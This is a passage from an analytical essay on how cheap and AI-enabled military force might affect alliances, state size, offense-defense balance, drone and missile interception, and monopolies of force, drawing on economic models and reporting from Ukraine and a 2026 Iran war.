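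Development costs may be easier to share than the cost of standing forces. Weapons on a border protect an ally whether or not it has paid for them, but allies can withhold a design or a trained AI model from a partner that hasn't contributed. Unless access depends on contributing, each ally would prefer the other to pay. An ally that paid for everything needed against the third population's 16 weapons would spend 8 on weapons and have 22 left, minus the cost of the system. With no weapons at all, it would still have 18 from the land it shares with its partner. Neither ally would therefore pay alone for a system that costs more than 4, even though sharing a cost of 6 would leave both better off.

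Real alliances often have one very large member, which may find it worthwhile to develop a system for its own use. Spolaore mentions that the United States provides defence for smaller NATO members and may benefit economically and politically from its leading position. Small members can then survive without paying the full fixed cost, as long as the leader lets them use its systems.

An ally may also break its promise. In the example, suppose that a partner has paid its half of the system and built its 4 weapons, but the other one keeps the system for itself when war comes. The abandoned partner loses all the land on its border with the third population and has 11 left. If it had signed only a non-aggression pact and developed its own system, it would have had 16. The shared system is the better choice only if the chance of the ally keeping its promise is above 42 per cent. At 75 per cent,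 the expected result is 20, so the partners would merge at any heterogeneity cost below 4. Fear of abandonment can therefore push countries towards a union even after they have agreed how to share the costs. (This assumes that they don't build extra weapons as a precaution.)

A broken promise does less damage if each partner holds its own copy of the jointly developed software and drone designs than if one country runs the satellites or data centres for the rest.

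Autonomous weapons might also change how far countries trust their allies. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* recommends that the United States develop technology that lowers the cost of mobilising, to make its promise to defend a third country more credible. But if Gartzke is right that a country shows little determination by losing machines, an ally may find a garrison of robots less reassuring than one of soldiers.

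### Unequal states and rulers who want revenue

Alesina and Spolaore concentrate almost entirely on states of equal size. They also examine slight shifts in a border, and find that the state that shrinks pays more per head for defence. If the risk of conflict is high enough, the citizens of small states want to join their larger neighbours. But the model treats every pair of foreigners as equally likely to quarrel. Spolaore's research with Romain Wacziarg found that closely related populations are more likely to fight each other. The neighbours who would lose least by sharing a government may therefore also have the most recent reasons to distrust each other.

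Defence is also only one reason for a state to be large. Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*, place states on a line too, but in their basic model people form larger states because trade is cheaper at home than abroad, and smaller ones because large states are harder to govern. A small state with open markets can therefore prosper without a large population. Spolaore describes earlier work in which trade, conflict and borders affect one another, so the same technology can lead either to many small states that trade and rarely fight or to a few large, hostile blocs. We couldn't predict which from the price of a frontier system.

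The assumption that citizens choose the borders matters more. In the starting example, the total of everyone's taxes and distance costs is lowest with five states, but the voters choose ten. David Friedman, in his review for the Independent Institute, calls this tendency towards small states an artefact of the assumptions. If distance from the government hurt a few people on the edge very badly, the majority could keep them in a state that was too large. A government can also pay its outlying regions to stay, which he suggests may explain the preferential treatment Quebec has obtained from Canada. By that logic, a higher fixed cost might lead governments to offer restless provinces more generous terms without changing the borders.

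The review also describes the version of the model in which rulers maximise revenue. As in Friedman's own theory, territory goes to whichever ruler values it most, so borders settle where they give all the rulers together the largest income. To stay in power, each ruler has to keep a fraction δ of the population above a minimum standard of living. Combining this rule with the conflict model gives:

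N = √((δg − pe)/(2K))

In the starting example, rulers who have to satisfy everyone create ten states, the same number that voters create. They create five if they have to satisfy only half the population, and three if they have to satisfy 40 per cent. Rulers who can ignore most people's preferences have less reason to keep their states small. So if machines allowed them to depend on fewer soldiers and supporters, states could grow even if the fixed cost of force stayed the same.

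Friedman doubts that dictators can ignore so many people. He quotes Ambrose Bierce's joke that an absolute monarch does as he pleases only as long as he pleases the assassins. If anyone in the population might revolt, the ruler has to keep everyone above the minimum, so δ is 1.

### From fewer states to actual mergers

The formula compares two sets of borders but doesn't explain how the world gets from one to the other. Going from ten equal states to nine would move almost every border, and a majority in each affected state would have to agree. Alesina and Spolaore concede that self-determination and voting aren't realistic in a global conflict. A state that refused to merge might instead be conquered with little regard for its citizens' views.

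Conquest has become rare, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that it hasn't disappeared. Gartzke sees signs that economic modernisation has shifted governments from conquest towards coercion, or pressing other countries to change their behaviour. Conquest works best for things an army can seize, like land and mines. But many disputes today are about policies, and a government that wants its neighbour to change a trade or security policy needs that neighbour's cooperation more than its territory. The conqueror would also have to govern people who didn't choose to join, so the heterogeneity cost could be far higher than in a voluntary union.

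AI-enabled force might weaken some of these restraints. Gartzke expects automation to benefit ground forces especially, and thinks the decline in wars over territory could reverse. Slides published by the American research firm NSI (2020) go further and raise the possibility of a "second colonial era", in which technologically advanced societies dominate those that can't protect themselves from military robots. Both arguments depend on machines being able to control a hostile population, which is much harder than destroying its army.

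As long as conquest stays rare and voluntary mergers need so much agreement, a higher fixed cost is more likely to change alliances than borders. Alesina and Spolaore say that the "countries" in their model could to some extent stand for groups of allies, although the model can't represent how allies bargain or free ride. The ten states might then form five alliances, each paying for one frontier system, rather than merge into five states. A country that depended on its ally's system might, however, have to follow that ally's foreign policy.

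## How attack and defence change when both sides field far more machines

A small country that can't count on its allies may still survive beside a much larger rival, and it doesn't have to match the rival's force to do so. It has to make conquest a bad bargain. Let V be the value of the territory to the rival, R the cost of ruling it afterwards, p the chance that an invasion succeeds, and C the cost of the fighting, including any damage at home. As a simplification, invasion pays only if:

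p × (V − R) > C

Suppose V is 100, R is 20, p is 0.9 and C is 30. The rival invades because its expected gain of 72 exceeds C. The small country could prevent this through denial, which means stopping the invading army. If that lowers p to 0.35, the expected gain falls to 28, which is less than C. The country could instead use punishment, which means hurting the invader until C exceeds 72, or make its territory so hard to rule that R rises above 67. None of these requires an army as large as the rival's.

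The important quantities are how many invaders a given force can stop and how much damage it can do. The ratio contest can't represent these well, because doubling both forces leaves its odds unchanged even though the border stays the same length.

### Two measures of the balance

Strategists often describe a period as favouring attack or defence, as if the weapons of the day settled the matter. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how the balance shifts when both sides invest more. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not Michelle Garfinkel, the co-author of *Economics of Conflict*.) They start from a very general contest function:

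E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success, such as the area it captures or the number of troops it gets past the defensive line. The function F can take any form.

They then define two measures of how easy attack is. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a chosen level of success. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the level of success the attacker can expect at a fixed ratio between the two investments. On both measures, a higher number means attack is easier.

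In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasion and of software vulnerabilities, growing investment on both sides first favours attack and later favours defence. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. Older definitions instead treated the balance between attack and defence as a constant. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones would call the balance 3 to 1, which implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

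### A border with ten sectors

In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates on a few sectors, but it can't put unlimited force into any one of them, because crowded units get in each other's way and make easy targets for artillery. The defender also has a local advantage, since advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. A military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point of attack, but Garfinkel and Dafoe use two to one in their illustration.

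The table describes a hypothetical border with ten sectors, each with room for 100 units per side, where the attacker loses two units to each defender. The third column shows how many attackers get through when the two sides have equal forces. The last two columns show the size of the attacking force needed to get 100 units through, and the resulting ratio-for-success.

| Defending force | Defenders per sector | Attackers through, equal forces | Attackers needed for 100 to get through | Ratio-for-success |
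|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 120 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 140 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 | 180 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 | 280 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 | 500 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

When each side has 200 units, the defender has 20 in every sector. The attacker fills two sectors with 100 units each, loses 40 in each, and gets 120 through. This is gap exploitation, in which the attacker chooses where to concentrate while most of the defenders wait in sectors that nobody attacks. When each side has 500 units, the defender can saturate its border by placing 50 in every sector, enough to stop the 100 attackers that fit there.

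Before the model existed, the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain density of troops to hold a front. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans attacked around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

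The early advantage to attack depends partly on how one measures success. As the forces grow from 100 to 200, the number of attackers who get through rises from 80 to 120, but their share of the attacking army falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If the defender's reserves behind the line grow in proportion to its army, a breakthrough by 120 may be easier to contain than the earlier one by 80. Measured by the share who get through, more force never helps the attacker in this example.

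### A small defender against a large attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe graph a formula that calculates success from a ratio. Their graphs assume equal investment, which a small polity can't expect, but the formula also works for unequal budgets. Suppose the polity has a budget of 50, its rival has 500, and both pay the same price per unit.

| Unit cost | Polity's units | Rival's units | Rival's units that get through |
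|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 5,000 | 0 |

A modest price cut worsens the polity's position, but a large one lets it close the border to a rival with ten times its budget. Only 1,000 of the rival's 5,000 units fit along the front, so the other 4,000 add nothing. In a ratio contest, the polity's odds would be the same in every row.

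This encouraging result depends on the rival attacking only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, and they suspect, without having explored it in depth, that further rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern. But they could for a much weaker defender. The rival loses 100 attackers in a sector but kills all 50 defenders, and it has plenty of units left for a second wave. Breaking open the sector costs the rival 100 units at 0.1 each, for a total of 10, which is the same as the ten units it lost at the original price of 1 each. If the rival can attack in repeated waves, cheaper force therefore gains the polity nothing unless it can refill the sector in time. Drones may help, since they can move between sectors much faster than soldiers.

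The effect of cheaper units also depends on how many can fit into a sector. If ten times as many drones as soldiers fit, the polity needs 5,000 units instead of 500 to saturate its border, so a tenfold cut in the price of each unit leaves the total cost of saturation unchanged.

### Why drone swarms might follow the pattern and missile defence might not

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise their models by treating any target as a surface with many points of attack. They list four conditions that together produce OD-scaling:

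- A point with the maximum defence holds, or very nearly holds.
- With enough investment, the defender can give every point the maximum defence.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to get well ahead of the defender at one point or more.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Defence can lose its late advantage if the defender can't cover the whole surface, or if even a fully defended point often falls.

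Missile defence probably fails on coverage. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.8, Q is 1 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, four of 100 missiles get through. With 1,000 missiles and 2,000 interceptors, 40 get through. Hits keep rising as both sides invest more, so adding missiles and interceptors at the same rate always favours the attacker. The ship could avoid this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, which would interfere with or destroy one another.

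A swarm of defending drones might form such a wall. The drones could hover in place, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that large enough swarms would eventually favour defence. But each interceptor drone now on the market can stop at most one or a few attackers before it has to be replaced, so it is more like an interceptor missile than the reusable defender they imagined. Guns and other weapons that can engage many drones in turn may be more important, but the model of two swarms doesn't describe them.

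### The front line in Ukraine

In the ground war in Ukraine, drones seem to have lowered the model's limit on crowding, because soldiers who gather for an attack become targets, which Davis calls the "mass effect." If only 20 attackers can safely gather in a sector instead of 100, ten defenders can stop them, and the ten-sector border needs 100 defenders instead of 500. Cheap sensors also make it harder to exploit a gap by surprise. But the defenders have to disperse too, and small groups may slip through a thin line that would stop a large assault.

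Drones help whichever side already holds the ground. Russia has taken and kept Ukrainian territory, and its drones make that territory harder to retake. A small polity would have to field its drones before an invasion, because afterwards the invader could use drones to protect the ground it had taken.

Ukraine's air defence looks more like the missile case. Reason's *America Spent a Fortune Shooting Down Cheap Drones* (2026) reports that a Russian air raid in June killed 22 people, and that President Zelenskyy said the shortage of Patriot air defence missiles was "no longer about financing". There weren't enough missiles to buy. Yet some parts of air defence have become cheap. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, describes how Ukraine tracks Shahed drones by sound, using microphones on mobile phone towers.

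Analysts disagree about how much of Ukraine's success is due to drones and how much to the Russian incompetence that Ferguson emphasises. Ukraine is also much larger than most polities whose survival is in question, so its experience is only a rough guide to how they would fare.

### Interceptors in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began on 8 April but collapsed in July. Iran responded to the attacks by firing drones and ballistic missiles at American forces and their allies, including several small, rich Gulf states.

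Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calculated that 541 drones launched at the United Arab Emirates cost Iran $11 million to $27 million, while stopping them cost the Emirates $253 million to $759 million. Grieco concluded that these costs clearly favoured Iran in a war of attrition. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported the calculations in March.

Firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone can still make sense if the drone threatens something more expensive. Iran destroyed an American radar that can cost about $500 million, according to CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates*. A drone with a 1 per cent chance of destroying such a radar threatens an expected loss of $5 million, which justifies firing a $4 million Patriot missile. The price gap between drone and missile decides the outcome only if the defender runs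 out of money or missiles.

The Americans had enough money, but their interceptor stocks fell quickly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the United States had used half to two-thirds of its combined stock of four interceptor types since June 2025, and that rebuilding it would take at least five years. Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) notes that the Pentagon doesn't publish its stocks, so the CBO had to compare reported use with past purchases.

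Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026) estimates that the United States fired about 80 SM-3s, its most expensive ship-launched interceptors, in the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The United States had 414 left that December. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* cites budget documents that list only 76 deliveries. Production of the newest Patriot interceptors is growing faster. Lockheed Martin delivered more than 600 in 2025 and has agreed to build about 2,000 a year.

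Cheap drones explain only part of this. The United States uses SM-3s against ballistic missiles. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* reports an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that American forces fired few Patriots, if any, at drones. They mostly used air-to-air missiles that cost up to $1 million. But Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones, and by late March Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its stock.

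The formula for missile defence assumes that the number of interceptors grows in step with attacks. When interceptors run low, the defender fires fewer at each missile and a larger share of the missiles get through. In the earlier example, firing one interceptor at each missile instead of two would raise the number of hits from four in 100 to 20. Reason reports that something like this happened shortly before the April ceasefire, when Iran was firing smaller barrages but hitting more often.

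It is still disputed who gained. President Trump claimed "virtually unlimited" stocks of mid- to high-grade ammunition, and the American commander in the region said he wasn't concerned at all, but CBS News reported that a Pentagon office had found "strategic inventory shortfalls". The Emirates shot down 92 per cent of what Iran fired at them in the opening days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* reports that American forces attacked more than 13,000 targets inside Iran in six weeks. Iran could hurt its enemies and make them use up missiles, but it couldn't protect itself from air attack.

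The shortage also affected countries outside the war. In May, the acting US Navy secretary said that Washington had paused arms sales to Taiwan to keep enough munitions for the war with Iran, although the defense secretary denied the connection. A small polity that relies on imported interceptors can lose its supply because of a war it is not fighting.

### Buying enough counter-drone systems

Long-range drones enlarge the surface a defender has to cover. Soldiers can cross only the parts of a border they can reach, but a Shahed drone can fly over the border to a power station or an airbase hundreds of miles away. If a defender has 100 such targets as well as ten border sectors, saturation may cost many times as much as it would for the border alone.

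The United States has this problem with its bases abroad. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that the Pentagon has invested in counter-drone systems for nearly a decade, but on too small a scale and with too little urgency. Existing radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying jets and often miss small, slow drones. In October 2023, two drones attacked al-Asad airbase in Iraq. American forces shot one down, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several soldiers. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that every unit needs some defence of its own, and that no single weapon can stop all drones.

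They recommend layers of guns, cheap rockets and jamming, plus shelters and other protection for when those defences fail. They consider high-power microwaves the most promising weapon against swarms, because one system can disable many drones without using up interceptors. That would bring air defence closer to saturation. The Pentagon has since sent a large shipment of counter-drone systems to the Middle East.

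Earlier researchers were more sceptical about attacking drones. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the engineering of radars and air defences and found that the drones of the time had no offensive advantage against modern integrated systems. Small size did little to delay detection, operators could adjust radars to notice slow aircraft, and raising the radar on a mast or an aircraft removed much of the benefit of flying low. Making drones stealthy would remove the low price that makes them attractive.

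They also doubted that numbers would be enough. The Pantsir, a Russian air defence vehicle, can fire 750 rounds before reloading, and defenders can use masses of drones too. But they conceded that mass "might very well yield an offensive advantage".

Their study covered only drones above 600 kilograms, because they thought smaller ones had too little range and payload to matter beyond local battles. That exclusion is hard to justify now that drones well below that weight attack at long range, in numbers that deplete a defender's stocks even when it intercepts most of them. Their argument that defenders would also benefit from new technology holds up better, since companies now compete to sell cheap interceptor drones.

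### More attacks and more layers of cyber defence

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyber conflict, attacker and defender search for flaws in the same software. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a "zero day", which the attacker can exploit before anyone fixes it. If there are N flaws and each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

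min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

Suppose there are ten flaws. The attacker can expect 1.6 zero days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. AI tools that search faster would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, as long as programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit sooner.

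A small polity doesn't have to do all this searching itself. It probably runs the same operating systems as everybody else, so it benefits when Microsoft or a foreign government finds and fixes a flaw, as long as it installs the fix.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for that year's Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, considers attacks on a single target with several layers of defence. Today, a large automated attack usually fails completely or succeeds completely, because every attempt uses the same method. AI agents could make each attempt different. If each of n defences fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of a independent attacks gets through all of them is:

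1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵃ

In Lohn's example, ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time face five attacks, and the chance of a breach is about one in 1,000. If the number of attacks rises a millionfold, to five million, increasing the defences from ten to 27 keeps the chance below that level.

This may understate the problem for a government with many networks to protect. If 1,000 targets each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a breach, the chance that at least one falls is 63 per cent. Nine more layers on every target would bring that chance below one in 1,000 again, but only if the layers fail independently. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one stolen password opens all the layers, adding more cannot bring the risk below 1 per cent. Each layer can also slow down the people who use the network.

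Lohn also models attackers who learn from their failures. Suppose 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5 per cent of attempts. The chance that anyone gets through is below 5 per cent. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each one or the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million. This assumes that when the defender catches an attacker, it repairs everything that attacker has broken. Speeding up both sides equally makes little difference, but if attackers get faster than the people or software that detect them, the defender needs more defences.

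These are mathematical models, not measurements of real attacks. They suggest that a small polity could protect its most important networks at moderate cost if it has people who can run the defences well.

### Which of denial, punishment and rule does cheap force provide?

The ability to punish is the easiest to buy. A few hundred long-range drones cost less than one advanced fighter aircraft and can damage refineries, ports and airbases far behind the front. But a threat to punish doesn't always deter. Iran reportedly had about 2,500 missiles at the start of March, and the threat of retaliation hadn't prevented the attack on it. A large country can usually punish a small one much harder in return, and the small country's cities and power stations are often all within range. If the small country has no nuclear weapons, its threats work best when its rival doesn't care very much about the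 territory.

Denial depends more on geography and preparation. Cheap drones help most on a short, known border, if the defender deploys them before the invasion and can replace its losses. They help much less against bombing from a distance, which may be all the rival needs to force a change of policy without taking territory. Cheap interceptors may improve the odds against drones, but stopping ballistic missiles still requires weapons that few countries can build.

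Cheap force helps least with governing territory. A drone can watch a street or kill the people in it, but it can't run a school or settle a land dispute. A small polity that only wants to survive doesn't need to govern anyone else's territory. It gains if its people can make occupation expensive, and cheap drones let them attack an occupier's patrols and supply trucks without an army. The occupier can also use drones to follow suspects and guard roads, so R might fall instead of rising.

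Resistance also changes the calculation slowly. In the opening example, the cost of ruling has to rise from 20 to more than 67. If resistance raises that cost by 5 each year, this takes almost ten years, and the population lives under occupation throughout. Resistance can prevent an invasion only if the rival expects this rise in cost before it attacks.

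## When a military lead becomes a monopoly of force

A leading state could win every war it chose to fight while dozens of other states kept their armies. To gain a monopoly of force, it would have to defeat those states before they caught up, with losses it would accept, and then keep them from rearming year after year. Economies of scale may help it win, but they don't guarantee that it can win in time or afford to keep its rivals disarmed.

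### The debate over private protection

Lane thought that the size of the natural monopoly of force changes with the art of war. In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, he adds that these changes make protection more expensive, because suppliers compete until new monopolies settle. Even if AI-enabled force eventually suits one very large supplier, a costly period of competition would probably come first. Lane also notes that taxpayers' alternatives limit what a monopolist can charge. A salt tax, for instance, could be higher in the centre of a kingdom than near the frontier, where people could smuggle. A worldwide monopoly would have no frontier, so smuggling across one could not limit its taxes.

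The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument about protection inside a society in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. The value of this protection depends on an agency's strength relative to its rivals, so customers leave an agency that loses fights for the stronger one that beats it. *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a hostile account in Mises Daily, describes how, in Nozick's argument, the dominant agency then becomes an "ultraminimal state", which forbids others to use force but protects only paying customers, and later a minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory.

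Friedman (1995), in *Anarchy is not chaos*, considers the worry that the strongest protection agency will always win. He replies that battles are expensive and dangerous for the people who live nearby, so customers would leave an agency that fought a lot. He also thinks the number of agencies depends on what size of agency protects people most efficiently. He guesses that the area of the United States would have nearer 10,000 agencies than 3, because police forces that serve a million people already seem far too large to be efficient.

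Reason's *The Anarchist Reply* responds to Professor Shenfield, who expected mergers or conquest to leave a single protection agency. It argues that protection agencies, like other firms, have an optimum size beyond which they become less efficient. Economies of scale therefore lead to monopoly only if they persist until one agency serves the whole market.

*Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?* looks for economies of scale among private security firms. If Nozick was right, lightly regulated markets should have fewer and larger firms, but the evidence suggests the opposite. However, governments stop these firms from fighting one another, so their size is better evidence about the cost of guarding buildings than about the cost of war.

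The economics website Econlib reports that a student objected to Friedman's view by asking why states have lasted for thousands of years if economies of scale are so weak. A likely answer is that policing and war favour organisations of different sizes. A town's police force may catch thieves efficiently and still be helpless against an invading army. Friedman himself says that the strong defeating the weak describes governments well, because their subjects can't easily change protectors. He writes that if everyone lived in a house trailer, a French president who announced conscription would wake up to an empty country. Something a little like this happened in Russia, where Ferguson reports that roughly a million people, many highly educated, left within months of the 2022 invasion. But the Russian state kept its territory and army.

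Agencies might also collude without merging. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, finds a natural monopoly in defence services highly implausible, but he takes seriously Cowen's argument that agencies could collude. They need one another's cooperation to settle disputes between their customers, so the established agencies can shut out a newcomer by refusing to deal with it. Large states could do something similar. Ferguson thinks the United States and China, the two likely AI superpowers, could enforce some degree of peace around the world if they cooperated. Such a cartel of force would last only as long as neither state expected to gain more by breaking it.

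### Applying the cost test

If each supplier has a fixed cost F and a marginal cost c, one supplier producing Q units pays F + cQ, while n suppliers dividing the same output pay a total of nF + cQ, which is always (n − 1)F more.

On paper, AI-enabled force therefore easily passes the test for a natural monopoly. Having one supplier instead of two saves the same amount whatever the marginal cost, but that amount is a larger share of the total cost when the marginal cost is low. Suppose 100 of the hypothetical drones are needed and each supplier has a fixed cost of 100. A single supplier then saves a third of what two would cost if each drone costs 1 to make, and almost half if each costs 0.1.

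But the formula leaves out costs that rise with size. Commanders have to coordinate their units, and each additional unit may interfere with all the others. Suppose coordination and interference add aQ² to the cost of a supplier with Q units. The table uses invented numbers to compare the old drone, with a fixed cost of 100 and a marginal cost of 1, with the new one, which has a fixed cost of 1,000 and a marginal cost of 0.1.

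| Case | a | Cost with one supplier | Cost with two | Cheapest number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drone, 1,000 units | 0.001 | 2,100 | 1,700 | 3 |
| New drone, 1,000 units | 0.001 | 2,100 | 2,600 | 1 |
| New drone, 10,000 units | 0.001 | 102,000 | 53,000 | 10 |
| New drone, 10,000 units, easier coordination | 0.00001 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 1 |

The higher fixed cost turns an industry with room for three suppliers into a natural monopoly. If cheaper drones then lead armies to field ten times as many, coordinating them becomes so expensive that ten suppliers would cost less than one. A monopoly returns only if coordination also becomes much easier.

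Ferguson argues that no human organisation can manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, but that AI models in large data centres could. Chinese companies have already flown displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones, though nobody was jamming or shooting at them.

Distance also puts a faraway supplier at a disadvantage. If half of its drones are lost or late on the way to the front, it has to build two for every one that a local defender builds. Some Ukrainian drones can hit targets up to 1,000 miles away, which reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it for a power on another continent.

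A distant supplier also lacks local knowledge. According to Ferguson, Ukrainian drone makers work directly with frontline units and change their products within weeks. A single supplier for the whole world would need such links on every front. One company could still sell the same basic design to many armies and leave each to adapt it. Even if that gave the company a monopoly on making drones, the armies would still command them.

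### Why an undercut army stays

When a large water company undercuts a small one, the small company loses its customers and saves money by closing. The customers still get their water, and they need the same amount however many companies compete to supply it. Armies are different because they exist partly to counter each other, so the force one side needs depends on how much its rival has. Tilly describes a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it, and he thinks governments often fit the description.

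By the cost test, this makes force an even stronger natural monopoly than water. In a ratio contest with r equal to 1 and a prize of 100, two equal rivals each spend 25. If they merged, they would save the full 50 and one of their fixed costs. But neither can get this saving by withdrawing alone, because the other would then take the prize.

Suppose one side's unit cost of force falls to a ninth of its rival's. A water company with the rival's disadvantage would lose every customer. In the ratio contest, with a prize worth 100, each side spends 9 and the rival still wins 10 per cent of the time. The rival's expected winnings are 10, so it keeps 1 after paying for its force. It has a reason to leave only if staying also involves a fixed cost above 1.

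Even an army that is losing a war of attrition may take years to disappear. Ferguson writes that Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits about 29,000. If those figures are right, a Russian force of 600,000 in the war would shrink by about 6,000 a month and take more than eight years to disappear.

Lower costs alone are therefore unlikely to drive rivals out. The leader has to conquer them, disarm them or persuade them to join it, and then prevent new rivals from appearing. Cheap weapons make that last task harder. A leader might be able to watch the few data centres and shipyards that produce frontier systems, but hundreds of workshops can make small attack drones.

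Volunteers can also raise the cost of conquest. Friedman, in *My Response to David Osterfeld*, gives the example of the Estonian Defence League, whose 16,000 volunteers train as insurgents and hold competitions almost every week. Estonia has 1.3 million people and an army of 6,000, which would have little chance against a Russian invasion. The volunteers aim to make one unprofitable. A league of the same relative size in the United States would have about four million members. (Estonia also belongs to NATO, so the absence of an invasion doesn't show that the league deters one.)

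### When the winner can reinvest

Models of a contest for a single prize leave out that the winner can use the prize to gain more. Land and taxes can pay for more force, which can then take more land. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* describes anarchy as a spontaneous but fragile order. If decisiveness is too high or incomes fall too low, that order can collapse into a hierarchy or a formless condition he calls "amorphy".

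A simplified example shows why decisiveness matters. Two sides start with 60 and 40 per cent of all resources, and each puts the same share of its resources into fighting. After each round, a ratio contest divides the resources between them again. The table gives the stronger side's percentage of the total.

| Decisiveness | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
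| r = 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| r = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| r = 2 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 |

The stronger side's advantage shrinks each round if r is below 1, and grows until that side has nearly everything if r is above 1. Hwang's estimates of r for battles include values below and above 1. But the example assumes that the winner can immediately use everything it captures. A conquered province that produces little, or needs a large garrison, adds less to the conqueror's force, so anarchy could survive a higher r than the table suggests.

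Incomes can fall too low for survival even when neither side has an advantage. In the same example, if each side chooses the level of fighting that gives it the highest long-run income, it devotes a share r/(2 − r) of its resources to force. With total resources of 100, each side has 50. At r = 0.5, each uses a third of that for fighting and keeps 33. At r = 0.8, each uses two-thirds and keeps only 17. If each side needs 20 to survive, anarchy fails at r = 0.8.

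A higher fixed cost can have the same effect. If each side in the r = 0.5 case must also spend 15 on a frontier system, it has 18 left, less than it needs to survive. Cheaper units wouldn't help, because both sides would still spend the same amount. The cost pattern under test could therefore end anarchy by leaving each side too little to survive, even if battles become no more decisive.

### Power that accumulates over generations

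*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society in which several families or groups compete for resources over many generations. Power includes connections and lobbying as well as weapons. It costs money to build and decays without upkeep. Each generation inherits some power, decides how much to add, and competes for a new prize in a difference contest, where the outcome depends on the gap in power between rivals. Adding power quickly costs disproportionately more than adding it slowly.

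Papazyan proves that only three outcomes are stable in the long run: the contenders are equal, a few of them share all the power, or one holds it alone. Closely matched rivals keep building because a little more power changes their odds a lot, while those far behind gain too little from each extra unit and eventually give up. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024), an earlier draft, connects this with patent races, where falling behind also discourages investment. If two of three rivals start close together and ahead of the third, each keeps building in response to the other until the third drops out, so an oligarchy can form without any agreement between its members.

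Equality at the highest level of power is stable only if:

k(N − 1)/N² > u

Here N is the number of contenders, k measures how much each unit of lead matters, as in the earlier difference contest, and u is the cost of maintaining one more unit of power, with the prize worth 1. When k is 4, a cost of 0.1 allows up to 38 equal contenders, a cost of 0.3 allows up to 12, and a cost of 0.8 allows only three. Above these limits, each contender faces so many equals that a little extra power hardly improves its chances, so it lets its power decay. If u is low enough, dictatorships and small oligarchies stay stable however large the society becomes. Papazyan concludes that power in large societies ends up in a few hands unless someone intervenes.

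Applied to states, the formula suggests that the number of equally powerful states rises when upkeep is cheap and falls when frontier systems are expensive. It doesn't imply that one state will win, because two equal rivals have the strongest incentive to keep up with each other. Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. If he is right, the model predicts a lasting rivalry between two leaders, while weaker states stop trying to match them. A state can stop competing with the leaders and still defend itself, but the model has no separate category for a small polity that only wants to be left alone.

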